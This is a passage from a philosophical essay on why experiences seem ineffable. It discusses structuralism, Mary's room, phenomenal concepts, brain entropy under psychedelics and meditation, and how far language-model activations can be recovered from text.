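Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, argue that a structural theory must also consider what the rest of the system computes, since this determines what the dimensions of neural activity are. Otherwise a brain's map of hues might have the same shape as its map of musical notes, which also form a ring because they repeat at each octave. This is Newman's problem again. Holger Lyre, one of Fink's co-authors, tries to solve it by appealing to spatial and temporal relations between neural events.

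Johannes Kleiner, who works on the mathematics of consciousness, stresses that scientists can use these methods without assuming that experience consists only of structure. He also asks which mathematical structures belong to experience. Colours can be ordered alphabetically, for instance, but nobody experiences blue as coming before green.

Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues propose to characterise an experience by all its relations to other experiences. They draw on category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects by the arrows between them. Its Yoneda lemma implies that two objects in a category are isomorphic if they have matching patterns of arrows from every object in that category. Applied to experience, the lemma would let researchers specify red without describing it in isolation. But isomorphic objects needn't be identical, and the lemma only compares objects within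 one category, so it doesn't show that Alice's red is the same as Bob's, or even that both belong in the same category.

### Matching colours without their names

Researchers can test whether structure alone identifies colours. Suppose Alice rates red and orange as 1 unit apart, orange and yellow as 2, and red and yellow as 3. Bob rates three colours without naming them, putting X and Y 3 apart, Y and Z 1 apart, and X and Z 2 apart. The only pairing that fits makes Y red, Z orange and X yellow. If both had placed orange exactly halfway between red and yellow, a pairing with red and yellow swapped would have fitted equally well.

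Kawakita and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, used a computer to do this with 93 colours. The method looks for the matching *T* that minimises

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Tᵢₖ Tⱼₗ

where Dᵢⱼ is the difference between colours *i* and *j* in one set of ratings, D′ₖₗ is the difference between *k* and *l* in the other, and Tᵢₖ is how strongly the matching links *i* to *k*. The computer doesn't know which colours correspond. The matching rate is the percentage that it pairs correctly, and random pairing would get about one in 93 right, or 1.08%.

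The researchers compared people with typical colour vision, people with atypical colour vision, and the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which judged colours from text. The similarity structure of people with typical vision matched GPT-4's well and GPT-3.5's less well. People with atypical vision matched neither GPT-4 nor people with typical vision:

| Atypical colour vision compared with | Correlation of ratings | Matching rate |
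|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | 1.08% |
| Typical colour vision | 0.57 | 7.53% |

These rates amount to one and seven colours out of 93. The correlations are much more impressive, but calculating them requires knowing in advance which colours correspond. Kawakita and colleagues explain that two groups can broadly agree about which colours are alike and still differ in ways that prevent the computer from finding the right match. They think red-green colour deficiency causes such a difference here.

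In a separate study of people alone, Kawakita's team found that the colour similarity judgments of groups with typical vision matched one another but did not match those of colour-blind people. Raja Marjieh and colleagues compared people's similarity judgments with those of GPT models for six kinds of stimulus, including colours, pitches and tastes, and found significant correlations for all six. Text apparently contains a lot of information about how similar sensations are to one another.

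A high matching rate between two groups is evidence against a swap that changes the relations between colours. It is weaker evidence about any one person, because the researchers pooled ratings within each group and could have missed a few people with unusual colour experiences. It also can't rule out Palmer's replacement qualities, which would produce the same ratings.

GPT-4's success illustrates the limit, because the model could have learned from text that orange is similar to red without anything looking orange to it. Its ratings may therefore have the same structure as people's even though a different relation produces them, as in Newman's example of the dots and the acquaintances. A structuralist can reply that the theory concerns relations between experiences, so it doesn't apply to a system that has none. But then we can't use a matching rate to determine whether the theory applies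 to a system.

### Does structure leave anything out?

Modest structuralism holds that language can convey only the structure of experience, not the qualities that have that structure. Relations need something to relate, and if different qualities could stand in the same relations, describing the relations would not identify which qualities a person has. On this view, a longer description would make an experience less ineffable to another person, but never fully communicable.

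Strong structuralism holds that an experience's relations fix its quality. If Alice's red were replaced overnight by a quality with all the same relations, including those to her memories and feelings, she would notice nothing, and it is hard to say what would have changed. Metzinger and Walde's evidence that a uniform coloured field soon stops looking coloured also suggests that colours depend on their surroundings. If strong structuralism is right, ineffability depends on how much structure a speaker has conveyed. "Orange is between red and yellow" conveys a little of the structure, and a complete set of comparisons would fully convey the experience.

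This view seems to make ineffability too easy to overcome. The 93 colours form 4,278 pairs. If Alice gave each pair one of eight ratings, her table would contain at most about 12,800 bits. She could convey that in five and a half minutes at ordinary speaking rates. A man blind from birth could memorise the table, but he still wouldn't know how red looks.

A strong structuralist can answer that the table describes the relations without making them hold between any of his own experiences. This is plausible, and Dennett can say the same of Mary. But then ineffability depends both on how much structure a speaker has transmitted and on whether the listener's brain can take on that structure.

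Modest structuralism has trouble explaining why people say their experience is ineffable. If Alice's experiences had different qualities but the same relations to one another, she would still say, just as often and as sincerely, that words fail to capture her red. The particular quality she has therefore makes no difference to her complaint. A modest structuralist can say the complaint is true, because Alice has some quality that her words don't convey. But to explain why she makes it, the structuralist has to look at the relations or at how she thinks about her own experience.

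## Do special concepts of experience explain it better?

Loss accounts, which attribute ineffability to lost detail, do little to explain why the word "red" seems not to convey even the experience of focal red. Some philosophers believe instead that we think about our own experiences with phenomenal concepts, which a person gets by having an experience and uses to think about it from the inside. If they are right, a description can't supply the concept, however much information it contains.

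### What Mary seems to learn

In 1982 Frank Jackson published the story of Mary, a scientist who has to study the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white television. She specialises in the neurophysiology of vision and learns every physical fact about it, including what a ripe tomato does to the retina and how the brain's response leads people to say "red". Then she leaves the room and sees a tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn what it is like to see red.

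He used the story to argue against physicalism, the view that all facts are physical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* summarises the argument roughly as follows. If physicalism were true, Mary would know everything about human colour vision before she left the room. But when she leaves, she learns what seeing colours is like, and this knowledge includes new truths. So physicalism is false. At least one real scientist, Knut Nordby, has been in a similar position. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Phenomenal Concepts and Phenomenal Knowledge* mentions him as a colour-blind colour scientist who wrote about Jackson's story.

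Mary faces none of the obstacles that loss accounts describe. She has unlimited time and can look up anything she forgets, so if she still can't work out how red looks, a narrow channel isn't the reason. Dennett denies that she would fail. Jackson later gave up the argument, and his *Postscript on Qualia* holds that enough physical information about our world would in principle let someone deduce the redness of red. Philosophers who think Mary would fail disagree about what she gains when she leaves. *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument*, by Chalmers, distinguishes learning a new fact, knowing an old fact in a new way, and merely gaining an ability.

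### An ability instead of a fact

David Lewis thought that Mary gains only abilities. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), he accepts that no lesson in physics or physiology could teach you the taste of Vegemite, a salty yeast spread. But he argues that tasting it gives you the abilities to recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict your own behaviour, such as whether you would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), he adds the ability to remember the experience.

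Lewis imagines a device that combines two machines, much as a clock radio does. One stores facts and answers questions about them. The other makes a template of any pattern it sees and uses the template to recognise the pattern later. Suppose the patterns are grids of 25 squares, each black or white, and someone types in all 25 values for one grid. The device can now answer any question about that grid, but it can't recognise the grid through its camera because it has no template. It can do so only after it has seen the grid once. The conditional entropy of the grid given the stored facts was already zero before then, so seeing the grid gave the device a new ability but no new information about the grid.

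Lewis uses "information" in a special sense, to mean something that rules out possibilities. Schwarz stresses this point, which most writers on the hypothesis overlook, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*. Entropy also depends on which possibilities remain open, so if Lewis is right, conditional entropy can't measure what Mary lacks.

Michael Tye has objected that a person can know what an experience is like without having these abilities. Someone looking at one exact shade of red knows how it looks, but given Raffman's memory constraint, she may be unable to recognise or imagine it a minute later. Lewis could reply that she has the abilities while she is looking, but then having them seems to be little more than having the experience. Earl Conee described the opposite case, in which a woman can visualise any shade between two others but has not yet visualised a particular one. She has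 the ability to imagine that shade but doesn't know how it looks. Other critics argue that knowing how to do something is itself knowledge of a fact, though Stoljar, in *Lewis on Materialism and Experience*, thinks Lewis can answer them.

### Concepts that require the experience

Other physicalists accept that Mary learns a truth but say that it concerns a fact she already knew in another way. Someone might know all about a species of cactus from a botany book, and also recognise a kind of cactus she walks past every day, without realising that it is the species in the book. She has two concepts of one species. On this view, Mary's books gave her a scientific concept of a certain brain state, and seeing the tomato gives her a phenomenal concept of the same state.

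Brian Loar developed the idea in 1990. He thought phenomenal concepts are recognitional, meaning a person uses them to judge "it's one of those again" without relying on any theory. According to Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Loar held that we recognise a kind of cactus by how it looks, which is a different property from being that kind of cactus, whereas we recognise a pain by how it feels, which is the property the concept refers to. Mary can't get such a concept from a book because she has to encounter an instance.

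David Papineau and Katalin Balog compare phenomenal concepts to quotation. A sentence that mentions the word "tomato" contains the word itself between quotation marks. Papineau proposed that a thought about an experience similarly has the form "the experience: —", with the experience itself, or an imagined copy, in the gap. Mary may know every detail of the brain state that belongs there, but she has nothing to fill the gap with until she has been in that state.

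Papineau later revised this proposal in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*. After seeing a red rose, Mary can think, truly, "I am not having that experience now, or even imagining it." The quotational account rules this out, because her thought would have to contain the experience or a copy of it. Papineau suggests instead that perceiving something for the first time creates a stored template, which later encounters or imagination can reactivate. This is close to Lewis's device, except that Papineau thinks Mary gains a new concept as well as an ability.

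In *Knowledge, Possibility, and Consciousness*, Perry (2001) compares Mary's new knowledge to knowledge people express with "I" or "now". In his best-known example, he followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with a torn bag, until he realised that he was the shopper. A longer description of the shopper might not have helped, because he needed to know that it described *him*. Mary likewise needs to think "this state", which she can do only when she is in it. Janet Levin defends a related view, in which a concept of an experience points to a type of state that the person can recognise again.

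Chalmers objects that ignorance of this kind depends on a person's point of view. Anyone else who knew all the objective facts would already know that Perry was the shopper. But another scientist in another black-and-white room could know every physical fact about Mary and still not know what she experiences when she sees a tomato. Moreover, Mary learns something when she discovers that "this state" is the one with a particular look, but she wouldn't learn anything from "this state is this state". Papineau objects that the word "that" can refer to something new on each occasion, whereas a person's concept of a bird in her garden keeps referring to the same bird.

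Despite these differences, the accounts explain Mary's failure in much the same way. To infer how red looks, she would have to reach a conclusion that uses a phenomenal concept of red. Her books contain only scientific concepts, and she can't form a phenomenal concept by combining them, however fast she reads.

### Where the predictions differ

Loss accounts and concept accounts differ most on very simple and very complicated experiences. The table compares the creature that sees only one red and one green, and has a word for each, with the person who has four colour words for 64 shades and with someone describing a street market.

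| What the speaker describes, and to whom | Information lost | Obstacle from phenomenal concepts |
|---|---|---|
| The creature's red, to someone who has never seen colour | None, because one word identifies it | The listener can't get the concept from any description |
| One of 64 shades, as "blue", to a sighted person | 4 bits | Little, because the listener can imagine various blues |
| A street market, to someone familiar with everything in it | A great deal | None, although the description could be very long |

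On a loss account, ineffability is a matter of degree and tends to increase with the amount of detail. On a concept account, even a one-bit experience can be inexpressible to someone who has never had it. So concept accounts explain the persistent puzzle about plain red, but they don't explain why Raffman's listeners can't name a slightly sharp B flat they have just heard, since hearing it has already given them whatever concept it could.

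However, the requirement to have had the experience can't be strict. David Hume suggested that someone who had seen every shade of blue except one could imagine the missing shade from its neighbours. Similarly, if you have tasted Marmite, you can learn something about Vegemite from being told that the two are similar. *Knowing What It Is Like* (2024) examines the conflict between two plausible claims: that a person must have had an experience to know what it is like, and that knowing this means knowing the answer to a question. If a comparison can provide part of the answer, concept accounts also allow degrees of ineffability. But the degree depends on what the listener has already experienced, not on how many bits the experience contains. This is close to Jakab's view that a speaker can describe a new experience only by combining elements the listener knows.

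### What kind of difference separates Alice from Mary?

Ji and colleagues apply their model to Mary by supposing that Alice describes seeing red to her. They explain Mary's failure partly by the difference between the two brains, which they distinguish from a lack of knowledge. They therefore think Lewis's view is closest to theirs and contrast it with Loar's, the view that Mary becomes acquainted with red, and the view that she is reminded of something she could already have worked out.

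They are right to distinguish knowledge from similarity, but their measure, the length of the shortest program that reconstructs the experience, doesn't capture the difference. If Alice's message includes a complete specification of her state, as Mary's library might, the program only has to copy it. Alice's experience would then be almost perfectly effable to Mary by this measure, even though Mary has no idea what red looks like.

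The overall difference between two brains also seems to be the wrong quantity. Seeing a tomato once teaches Mary what red is like but changes only a little of her brain, so the program that converts a specification of her brain into one of Alice's may be nearly as long afterwards as before. A small difference in their visual systems could be decisive, while a vast difference in their childhood memories might not matter at all.

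Ji and colleagues agree with concept theorists that Mary needs to be in a certain state and can't get there just by storing a description of it. Their account isn't quite a phenomenal-concept account, though, because they don't say how Mary thinks about red once she has seen it, or why she then considers her books incomplete. The two approaches can be combined. In 2005 Murat Aydede and Güven Güzeldere used Dretske's theory of information to build an account of phenomenal concepts, in which people think about an experience by reusing the concept they apply to the colour they are seeing.

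### Chalmers's master argument

Chalmers argues that no account of phenomenal concepts can do what physicalists want. Let P be a complete physical description of the world, C the claim that people have concepts with some special feature, and E our epistemic situation, which includes what Mary learns. Physicalists want P to explain C, and C to explain E.

Chalmers tests this with zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to us but have no experiences. Physicalists who rely on phenomenal concepts usually admit that zombies are conceivable, though they think them impossible. If we can conceive of zombies without the special feature, then P doesn't explain C, for the same reason that it doesn't seem to explain consciousness. Direct acquaintance with an experience would be such a feature. If instead zombies must have the feature, as they would if it were only a disposition to recognise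 certain brain states, then a zombie Mary would have it too. But she would learn nothing like what Mary learns on leaving her room, because there is nothing it is like for her to see red. So C doesn't explain E.

Balog has replied that zombies might be in the same epistemic situation as us. When a zombie says "I am phenomenally conscious", its words may refer to one of its brain states, and so be true. Chalmers asks us to imagine two zombies arguing about whether they have consciousness beyond their functional states. He thinks the one who denies it would be right. A physicalist may doubt that such intuitions about zombies are reliable, since the strategy is supposed to explain where those intuitions come from. Carruthers and Veillet also defend the strategy in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*. Malatesti argues in *Thinking about Phenomenal Concepts* that the master argument doesn't advance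 the debate.

A physicalist could also accept that P leaves C unexplained and say that our special concepts produce this new gap too. Chalmers considers this reply circular. He allows that it might be informative, but it wouldn't give anyone who doubts physicalism a reason to accept it.

A third, more modest reply matters most for ineffability: phenomenal concepts may explain only why people can't deduce beliefs about experience from physical beliefs. Chalmers finds it plausible that zombies' beliefs would be disconnected in the same way, so a physical explanation of the disconnection may be possible. He objects that this is not enough to defend physicalism, because Jackson's argument is about what Mary *knows*. But ineffability can be explained without defending physicalism. A disconnection between phenomenal and physical concepts could explain why reading doesn't tell Mary how red looks,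 even if the master argument succeeds.

### Did Mary already have the concept?

Derek Ball and Michael Tye both argued in 2009 that phenomenal concepts don't exist, though Tye had earlier defended them. The argument relies on Tyler Burge's observation that people can have a concept without fully understanding it. For example, a man who believes he has arthritis in his thigh is wrong, because arthritis affects only joints, but his belief is still about arthritis. He has the concept because he uses the word as part of a community whose doctors know what it means.

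Mary belongs to such a community too. While she is in her room, she can wonder what it is like to see red, and when she sees the tomato she can think, "So that's what I was wondering about." Both thoughts seem to require the same concept. If she already had it in the room, she didn't need the experience to get it, so it isn't a phenomenal concept.

Defenders can reply that Mary had the concept in the room only by relying on other people, and that she needs the experience to master it. This saves the explanation, but the word "concept" now matters less than what mastery adds, which might be a template, an ability or, in Tye's view, acquaintance with the colour. A description would not provide any of these, so Mary is still ignorant in the room, and Ball and Tye's argument changes only what we should call her ignorance.

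### Where the two explanations meet

Loss accounts and concept accounts mostly explain different kinds of ineffability. A loss account can explain why descriptions are incomplete, and a concept account can explain why even a complete description doesn't give the listener the experience. The two accounts offer competing explanations of why people who can see and name red feel that the name is inadequate. If this feeling comes from an estimate of lost detail, it should be stronger for obscure shades than for focal red. If it comes from comparing a public word, which a blind person can also use, with a concept that depends on seeing, focal red should seem as hard to describe as obscure shades.

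The two approaches may also be more similar than they look. An engineer could easily add a third part to Lewis's device that turns stored descriptions into templates. Yetter-Chappell's *Dissolving Type-B Physicalism* describes a similar agent, who has phenomenal concepts and full physical knowledge and is wired to work out immediately which physical states go with which experiences. If such an agent is possible, phenomenal concepts alone do not make experience inexpressible, and Mary's problem is partly that her brain lacks the right wiring.

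In Kanai's terms, Mary appears able to reach the state of seeing red through her eyes but not through words. Her books could contain all the relevant bits, and she could remember every one, without this having the necessary effect on her visual system.

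## What do psychedelic and meditative states show?

Drugs and meditation can put people's brains into states that are new to them, whereas Mary's books can't put her brain into the state of seeing red. People often say afterwards that they can't describe the experience in words. Researchers can record brain activity during these states and test whether experiences seem harder to describe when the activity is more varied.

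### From William James to a questionnaire

In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), the psychologist and philosopher William James made ineffability the first of four marks of mystical states. In his definition, people who have been in such a state say that no words can adequately report it, and it follows that they cannot pass its quality on to anyone else. He compared this to explaining love to someone who has never been in love.

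Another of James's marks of mystical states is the feeling of having learned something profound. James had tried nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, and wrote that it seems to reveal deep truths, which escape the user as the gas wears off, and that any words that remain turn out to be nonsense. So a person can feel sure they learned something important that they can't put into words, even if they learned little.

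The philosopher Walter Stace built on James's account. *Embodied Transformation* (Ritschel and Wagoner, 2026) reports that he identified seven features of mystical experience, including unity, paradox and ineffability, and that psychologists based the Mystical Experience Questionnaire on his work. Three of the 30 items in its standard version measure ineffability. They cover roughly whether words could describe the experience adequately, whether a description could do it justice, and whether it would be hard to communicate to people who haven't had a similar one. Respondents don't have to attempt a description, so a high score shows that the experience seems ineffable to them, not that a description failed.

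Researchers commonly classify an experience as mystical if it scores above 60%. Because the ineffability items count towards the score, mystical experiences are ineffable partly by definition. Ritschel and Wagoner prefer to treat mystical experience as a matter of degree.

### The entropic brain

Robin Carhart-Harris and colleagues introduced the entropic brain hypothesis in *The entropic brain* (2014), after scanning volunteers who had taken psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. In *The entropic brain today* (2026), Carhart-Harris now claims that, within limits, the more unpredictable a person's spontaneous brain activity is, the more expansive their conscious experience feels. He offers this as a description of conscious states, not an explanation of why they exist.

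Brain entropy is low in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in coma, and it rises under psychedelics. The stimulants methamphetamine and methylphenidate did not raise it, so being more alert is probably not enough to increase brain entropy.

Researchers often test the hypothesis with Lempel-Ziv complexity, which measures how hard a signal is to compress. They first turn a recording into zeros and ones, writing 1 when the signal is stronger than its average and 0 when it is weaker. A program then works through the string from left to right and makes a cut as soon as it has a piece that differs from all the earlier ones. It cuts ten zeros into four pieces:

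0 | 00 | 000 | 0000

But it cuts a more varied string of ten digits into six:

0 | 1 | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11

More pieces mean a higher score. Researchers usually divide this score by the score for the same digits in random order, so a completely random signal scores about 1. For long strings, the method gives a good estimate of entropy.

### LSD, ketamine and psilocybin

Schartner, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2017), in *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses*, applied this method to recordings from magnetic sensors around the head. Participants rested with their eyes open after taking a placebo and after taking LSD, psilocybin or ketamine, an anaesthetic that has psychedelic-like effects at low doses. The table shows how many had more varied brain activity on the drug than on the placebo. The figures are for variety over time at single places in the brain, adjusted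 for changes in the strength of different brain rhythms.

| Drug | Participants | Share with more varied activity than on placebo | Significant for the group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSD | 15 | 93% | Yes |
| Ketamine | 19 | 100% | Yes |
| Psilocybin | 14 | 86% | No |

The two people whose activity did not become more varied on psilocybin also reported the weakest effects. Participants rated 14 statements, such as "I saw geometric patterns". For ketamine and psilocybin, people with larger increases in signal diversity tended to give higher ratings overall, with correlations above 0.5. The LSD ratings showed no such relationship, perhaps because they concerned the peak of the experience, an hour or two before the recording. None of the statements was about putting the experience into words.

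Later studies found similar increases, and Carhart-Harris cites one in which signal diversity under DMT, another psychedelic, correlated with how rich people said their experience was. But the result depends on the measure. Researchers can also send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure how complex the brain's response is. *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* reports that psilocybin made spontaneous activity more varied but did not make this response more complex, and *Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses* reports the same for ketamine. Carhart-Harris counts the psilocybin result in favour of his measure, since people's experience did change. But the response to a pulse also depends on how well brain regions influence one another, so the two measures may track different things.

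### Fourteen measures of entropy

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in the brain, has produced less consistent results. Thirteen earlier fMRI studies of psychedelics had used 14 different measures of entropy. In *Multi-metric evaluations of acute psychedelic effects on fMRI brain entropy*, McCulloch, Olsen and colleagues (2026) applied all 14 to 121 scans of 28 healthy people, taken before and after a dose of psilocybin. They compared each measure with the drug's blood level, its estimated effect on brain receptors, and how intense people said its effects were.

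Of the 14 measures, five rose consistently with these effects, one rose inconsistently, and eight did not. The strongest correlations, up to 0.78, were with how much the connection between two brain regions varied from moment to moment. Another of the five, the irregularity of the signal, rose when the researchers looked at the signal every two seconds but fell when they looked every ten, and the rise appeared with only two of six alternative ways of cleaning the data. Some of the measures were negatively correlated with each other, so "brain entropy" isn't a single quantity.

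Carhart-Harris replies that the measures aren't equally suitable. fMRI is too slow to capture rapid changes but shows spatial patterns well, so he favours measures that use this strength. McCulloch and colleagues object that the hypothesis never specified which entropy should rise, so it is hard to say whether their results support it. If researchers choose a measure because it rises under psychedelics, another rise can show that the effect is reliable, but it is weak evidence that entropy is what matters.

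Even the measures that rise might have little to do with ineffability. None of the studies described here correlates entropy with ratings of ineffability. McCulloch and colleagues mention a study in which Lempel-Ziv complexity rose even though people felt no effect of the drug.

### More varied signals, more varied words

Higher entropy in a brain signal does not necessarily mean a richer experience. Television static is much harder to compress than a film, but few viewers would say it gives them a richer experience. In Ji and colleagues' model, the entropy of brain activity only sets an upper limit on richness. Even a richer experience would be more ineffable only if people's reports failed to convey the extra information.

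Psychedelics may also affect the reports. According to Carhart-Harris, researchers have found that people's speech has higher entropy under psychedelics, an effect they call "the entropic tongue". More varied speech can convey less. The speaker with four colour words for 64 shades conveys 2 bits and loses 4. Suppose that on a drug she uses eight words equally often, but a given shade could lead her to say any of four of them at random. The entropy of her speech rises from 2 bits to 3, but 2 of those bits are noise:

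I(experience; word) = H(word) − H(word|experience) = 3 − 2 = 1 bit

She now loses 5 bits instead of 4, although her experience is no richer. A drug could therefore make an experience more ineffable just by disrupting speech. This can't fully explain high scores on the Mystical Experience Questionnaire, because people usually complete it after the effects have worn off, when they can speak normally again. But by then they may have forgotten much of what happened.

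### Pure awareness

Some meditators report "pure awareness", in which they are awake and aware of being aware but have few or no thoughts, sensations or feelings of being a self. Philosophers and scientists also call this minimal phenomenal experience. Meditators have long treated it as the prime example of something words can't express. But if experiences seem ineffable because they contain so much, an almost empty experience should be easy to describe.

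In *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, Gamma and Metzinger (2021) asked meditators to choose one experience of pure awareness and answer 92 questions about it, mostly on scales from 0 to 100. They analysed 1,403 responses from 57 countries. When they asked whether pure awareness was the simplest kind of experience the meditator knew, the median answer was 80.

Gamma and Metzinger asked people, "Is it possible for you to put your experience of pure awareness into words?" They used factor analysis to group questions that people tended to answer in similar ways. This question fit into none of the 12 groups, and the 12 factors together accounted for only about 7% of the variation in its answers. The answers had almost no link with how much thought or sensation people reported, although a link would be expected if extra content made these experiences harder to describe.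 People who described their experience as empty were slightly less likely to say they could put it into words.

A single question is an unreliable measure, though. About half the participants in the same survey gave answers more than 10 points apart to two nearly identical questions. The survey also asked for written descriptions, and 1,171 people supplied one, so they could say something about even this example of an ineffable experience.

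Gamma and Metzinger suggest three reasons why pure awareness is hard to describe. During complete absorption, a person has no intention or capacity to report the experience, categorise it or deliberately memorise it. The experience is also unlike familiar sensations, so comparisons don't help. And it seems perfectly smooth, with no parts for a description to start from. This last reason resembles Jakab's claim that pure red is ineffable because it has too little structure. Metzinger and Walde had criticised that claim, but their criticism is compatible with the smoothness explanation, because smoothness could leave a speaker with little to say even if adding structure would never give a listener the experience.

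### High entropy with little content

The original entropic brain hypothesis would predict low brain entropy during pure awareness, because the experience contains so little. But several studies have found more varied brain activity in meditators during deep absorption. The drug 5-MeO-DMT, which can produce similarly empty states, may have the same effect.

Mago, Lopez-Sola and colleagues (2026), in *The Complex Brain Hypothesis*, try to explain this by separating entropy from complexity. Carhart-Harris is one of their co-authors. They assume that the brain starts with expectations about the world and revises them in response to the senses. If P(x) is the probability the brain first gives to a possibility *x*, and Q(x) is the probability after revision, the complexity of its beliefs is

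Σ Q(x) log₂ [Q(x)/P(x)]

This measures how far the evidence has changed the brain's beliefs, and Mago and colleagues think the richness of experience depends on it. They suggest that psychedelics and absorption both loosen the brain's expectations, which raises entropy. Under psychedelics such as LSD, the senses still strongly influence the brain, so it treats small fluctuations as meaningful and produces vivid content. In absorption, the brain gives the senses little weight, and its beliefs barely change.

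The two quantities can diverge. For example, suppose all the possibilities the brain is considering are equally likely, and evidence can only rule some of them out.

| State | Possibilities before evidence | Possibilities after evidence | Final entropy | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perception | 4 | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Vivid psychedelic state | 16 | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Deep absorption | 16 | 16 | 4 bits | 0 bits |

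Entropy is higher than normal in both psychedelic and meditative states, but complexity is higher only in the psychedelic state. Mago and colleagues compare this to stirring cream into coffee. Entropy keeps rising as the cream mixes in, but the pattern is hardest to describe when the cream forms swirls. Once the coffee is uniformly brown, the entropy of its particles is highest, yet "brown" describes its appearance well.

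The proposal fits the results it was designed to explain, but it includes no new measurements of the complexity of people's beliefs. It also predicts low entropy in one kind of meditation, "nondual" awareness, and the evidence cited for this comes from a single practitioner. Carhart-Harris similarly accepts in his own paper that some states feel expansive without being rich in content. If so, we couldn't infer how much information an experience contains from how expansive it feels, even if we could measure that feeling reliably.

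Pure awareness is therefore a difficult case for the view that experiences seem ineffable because they contain more information than people can report. A defender could appeal to Ji and colleagues' suggestion that the brain estimates how much information it loses. If that estimate reflected all the varied brain activity that never reaches speech, both vivid and empty states might seem ineffable. But in empty states this impression would be misleading, because the lost information was never part of the experience.

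### States without words

These states may be hard to describe because they are unfamiliar. Carhart-Harris describes a study in which people who had never taken a psychedelic before rated the effects of a high dose of psilocybin as the most unusual state of consciousness of their lives. In the attractor model, such a drug might push brain activity into regions where the person has learned no attractors, or where the nearest one is linked to a poorly fitting phrase such as "geometric patterns". These studies did not test this explanation. If it is right, people should get better at describing such states with practice, as Dennett's guitar listener does with overtones.

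Experienced meditators make this explanation less convincing. Gamma and Metzinger's participants had been meditating for a median of ten years. Tibetan Buddhists have had terms for "self-knowing timeless awareness" for many centuries, and Indian philosophers have a word, *sākṣin*, for a consciousness that witnesses everything but can't itself become an object of knowledge. Meditators still call the experience ineffable even though these terms exist.

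However, years of meditation may give people little practice at description. A wine taster can try out words while tasting, but someone in complete absorption can't do so without ending the state. Meditators' terms may also work well between practitioners and fail only with outsiders, as accounts based on phenomenal concepts would predict. Yet Gamma and Metzinger warn that even their participants may have understood "pure awareness" in different ways.

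### Expecting words to fail

People may also call an experience ineffable because they have learned that such experiences are supposed to be. This would explain why they say it about both crowded and empty states, whatever their brain entropy. Gamma and Metzinger use the term "theory contamination" for the general problem that the doctrines of a tradition or teacher influence how people answer. Some meditators refused to take part in research because they considered the experience too ineffable to study. The survey therefore probably missed some of the strongest believers in ineffability, and many who did answer may have learned the idea from the same traditions.

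Similar expectations could affect psychedelic research. James's description of mystical states influenced Stace, whose list shaped the questionnaire. Volunteers who have read about mystical experiences may recognise its items as the right things to say. But people can also keep using a conventional phrase because it fits what they feel, so learning "beyond words" from a book doesn't show that someone is using it wrongly.

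Comparing religious and secular meditators would help only a little, since secular meditators also read about meditation. Studying people who enter such a state without seeking it would be more informative. Gamma and Metzinger note that people have reported an experience of "pure being" during fainting and accidents, when they are less likely to expect anything mystical.

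## Would an artificial network report ineffable experience?

If we should expect reports of ineffability from any physical system with detailed internal states and a narrow output, we should expect them from some artificial networks. Researchers also control what an artificial network learns, whereas most people who call an experience ineffable have already heard others do so.

### From losing detail to reporting the loss

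Suppose a network with a camera and four lamps replaced the speaker who has four colour words for 64 shades. Signalling a shade with one of the lamps would still lose 4 bits of information about it, but the network, like Dretske's gear-change device, would light the right lamp and do nothing else.

To report the loss, the network also needs an internal estimate of it, which Ji and colleagues think a system could compute. The estimate must be able to affect an output, such as a fifth lamp that means "there was more". Finally, something must prompt the network to light the fifth lamp, either a question from someone or training that rewarded it for doing so.

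An engineer could easily wire in all of this, but the fifth lamp would then be evidence only of the engineer's design. It would be more interesting if a network developed the estimate and the signal by itself while learning to do something else. Loss of information doesn't guarantee that, because a network whose listeners never ask for more detail gains nothing from estimating how much it has left out.

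### Seventeen bits out of 65,536

Language models seem to be an extreme case of a system with large internal states and small outputs. They read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token it produces carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 128,000). Just before choosing a token, the model represents the text so far as an activation vector, a list of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the vector takes up 65,536 bits of storage, nearly 3,900 times as much as the token can carry.

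This ratio is misleading in the same way as Zheng and Meister's sifting number, because it treats storage as information. Chaabouni and colleagues' colour-naming networks are a simpler example. Each layer of the network that names the colours contains 1,000 numbers, which take up 32,000 bits at 32 bits each. But the network's input is always one of 330 colours, and a given colour always produces the same 1,000 numbers, so the layer's entropy is at most log₂ 330, or 8.4 bits. Similarly, a language model calculates its activations from the text, so after ten tokens they can't contain more than about 170 bits of information about it.

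The model's output also isn't limited to one token. Anyone who has the whole text and the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can run the model again and recompute its activations, apart from small rounding differences between computers. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, but this doesn't matter because the chosen tokens become part of the text. Ignoring the rounding,

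H(activations | full text, weights) = 0

An observer can recover all the information in the activations from the full text and the weights, but almost none of it from the last token alone.

A reader who has the full text but not the weights is like Bob listening to Alice. The reader may understand every sentence and still be unable to reconstruct the state that produced it. By Ji and colleagues' measure, the missing program could be as long as the weights, which for 8 billion weights at 16 bits each is 128 billion bits. Someone with both the text and the weights could recompute the network's state. Nobody could do the same for a person's brain state, because it depends on decades of experience and on the condition of the body, and there is no complete record of either.

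### Can we recover the text from the activations?

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) argues that a language model's activations almost never lose information about the text, whereas a network settling into an attractor loses information about its starting point. The paper proves that, with probability one, a standard language model is injective, meaning that it gives every possible prompt a different activation vector at its last token.

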